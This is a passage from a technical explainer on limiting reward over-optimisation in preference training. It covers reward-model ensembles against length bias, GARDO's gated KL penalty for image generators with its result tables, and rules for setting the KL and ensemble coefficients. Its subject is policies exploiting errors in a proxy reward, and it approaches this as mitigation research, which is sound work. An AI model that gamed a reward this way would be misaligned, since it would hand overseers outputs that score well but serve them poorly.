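| e-DPO | Five reward models | Yes |

When the data favoured shorter summaries or had no length bias, all three distillation variants beat DPO, and e-DPO generally did best. When longer summaries won more than 60 per cent of the time, d-DPO did best, so the added caution no longer helped. DPO with the KL term but without distillation did no better than the distilled variants. No variant used five reward models without the KL term, so the experiment can't show whether the ensemble needs it.

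The ensemble worked because it was designed for an expected error, length bias. Its members were trained on subsets in which the longer summary won 20, 40, 50, 60 or 80 per cent of the time, so they had different length biases. When the policy's data favoured short summaries, the policy mostly followed reward models with the opposite bias. An ensemble made from checkpoints of one reward-model run gave no improvement. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no deliberate bias, a Gemini judge preferred e-DPO to DPO in 49.7 per cent of comparisons and DPO to e-DPO in 46.9 per cent.

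### Penalising only doubtful samples

A uniform KL penalty also slows improvements that the reward model scores correctly. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, therefore apply it only to samples with a suspicious reward. The method trains image generators, and its gate works as follows:

1. Score each image in a batch with the proxy reward and with two other models, one for aesthetic quality and one for human preference.
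2. For each of the three scores, calculate the share of the batch that the image beats.
3. Subtract the average share for the two other models from the share for the proxy.
4. Apply the KL penalty only to the images with the largest differences, initially the top 10 per cent.

An image that beats 95 per cent of the batch on the proxy but only 10 and 20 per cent on the other two scores gets an uncertainty of 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. One that beats 60 per cent on all three gets zero. Using ranks avoids mismatches between reward models with different zeros and scales. Unlike a variance, the measure ignores images that the proxy underrates. The penalised share grows by a tenth when average uncertainty rises above its highest value over the previous 20 epochs, and shrinks by a tenth when average uncertainty falls below its lowest value over that period.

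In the three-response example, suppose the gate penalises C and leaves A and B alone. The policy then drops A, because nothing restrains the move to B, and the optimum depends on β as follows:

| β | Uniform penalty: share of C | True reward | Gated penalty: share of C | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.51 | 0.3% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 8% | 0.51 | 2% | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 86% | −0.75 | 100% | −1.00 |

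The gate lets a developer use a large β without blocking the improvement from A to B. But the result is worse than with a uniform penalty if β is too small, or if the other models share the error and C passes the gate. Gating removes the protection against shared errors that made the two remedies complementary. The loss of A also shows how optimisation without a penalty reduces variety. GARDO counters this by giving above-average images more weight if they differ from other images for the same prompt.

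GARDO also resets the reference to the current policy after 100 steps, or sooner if the KL loss passes a small threshold. He et al. tested it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with two proxies, one measuring whether an image contained the requested text and the other whether it showed the requested objects in the right number, colours and positions. HPSv3, a learned preference score that neither the proxies nor the gate used, provides a separate check on quality.

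| Method | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Object accuracy | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No KL penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| Uniform penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| Gate and resets, β = 0.04 | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| Full GARDO, β = 0.04 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

For the same number of training steps, the gate and resets recovered nearly all the accuracy lost with the uniform penalty and about 60 to 65 per cent of the HPSv3 score lost in unpenalised training. The uniform penalty still gave the highest HPSv3 scores, so the gate improved the trade-off without removing it. In a harder test, models trained to draw up to nine objects had to draw ten. GARDO succeeded 38 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent without a penalty and 9 per cent with a uniform penalty at β = 0.04.

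He et al. tested GARDO without its diversity term but never separated the gate from the resets. Resetting the reference weakens a KL penalty by itself, so the resets may account for part of the faster learning. The gated penalty was also weaker on average, since a β of 0.04 on a tenth of the images averages 0.004 per image. Testing a uniform β of 0.004, or penalising a random tenth of the images, would show whether choosing uncertain images matters. With another training algorithm, full GARDO did better than a uniform penalty at the same β of 0.04, scoring 0.95 instead of 0.72 on objects and 12.17 instead of 11.51 on HPSv3, but this comparison didn't separate the gate from the resets either.

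A penalty can also vary with the reference model's confidence. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weights the penalty on each token by how certain the reference model was, which leaves the policy freer where that model was unsure. It reports better results than a standard KL penalty in the setting it tests. However, the reference model's uncertainty about the next token doesn't indicate whether the reward is reliable, so this method addresses exploration more than reward errors.

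### Setting two coefficients

The best values of the KL coefficient β and the ensemble penalty's coefficient depend on each other and on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score halves the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward. It also quadruples a variance penalty, which doubles that penalty's relative strength, while a standard-deviation penalty keeps the same relative strength. Copying both coefficients from a project with a different reward scale can therefore change the balance between the two penalties as well as how conservative the training is overall.

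Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, propose setting both with one number. They replace the ensemble's scores with

−β log [ average of exp(−rᵢ/β) ]

Suppose an adversary chooses weights for the ensemble members to minimise their weighted mean score plus β times the KL divergence of those weights from equal weights. The resulting minimum approaches the unweighted mean for large β and the lowest member's score for small β. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO) with λ = 1/(2β). This relation holds when the scores are rescaled, because doubling them requires twice the β and half the λ.

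The variance version can be far too pessimistic when β is small. If four models score C at 5 and the fifth scores it at −1, the exact formula at β = 0.5 gives −0.20, but the variance version gives −1.96, which is lower than any member's score. At the β of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, the rule would set λ to 50, but they used 0.1 in PPO. Hahami and colleagues, who present no experiments, acknowledge that restraint on the policy and caution about the reward need not use the same coefficient, and suggest that tuning λ separately may compensate for poorly calibrated uncertainty. They also estimate that a variance from five members has a relative error of about 71 per cent.

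A developer who tunes the coefficients separately can't choose them by proxy reward, because it is usually higher with weaker penalties. In Zhai and colleagues' ablation, choosing by proxy reward would have selected the over-optimised run. They don't report values for their two coefficients or a procedure for choosing them. Fisch and colleagues tried seven values of β between 0.01 and 100 on validation data, and the best value depended on the length bias in the labels. Their second coefficient, γ, needed less care, since raising it gradually or holding it constant gave similar results.

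Without a gold reward, the choice has to be based on people's judgements of outputs for held-out prompts, or on an evaluator that isn't used in training or in the uncertainty estimate. Two of the scores that He and colleagues report as unseen, aesthetic quality and ImageReward, also control GARDO's gate, so HPSv3 is better evidence.

Having people evaluate a full grid of coefficients is expensive. Five values of each coefficient require 25 training runs, and 400 comparisons per run would take 10,000 judgements. A win rate near 50 per cent would still have a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so part of the top run's lead would probably be due to chance. A developer could screen the runs with an automatic evaluator, then ask people to compare the best few on new prompts.
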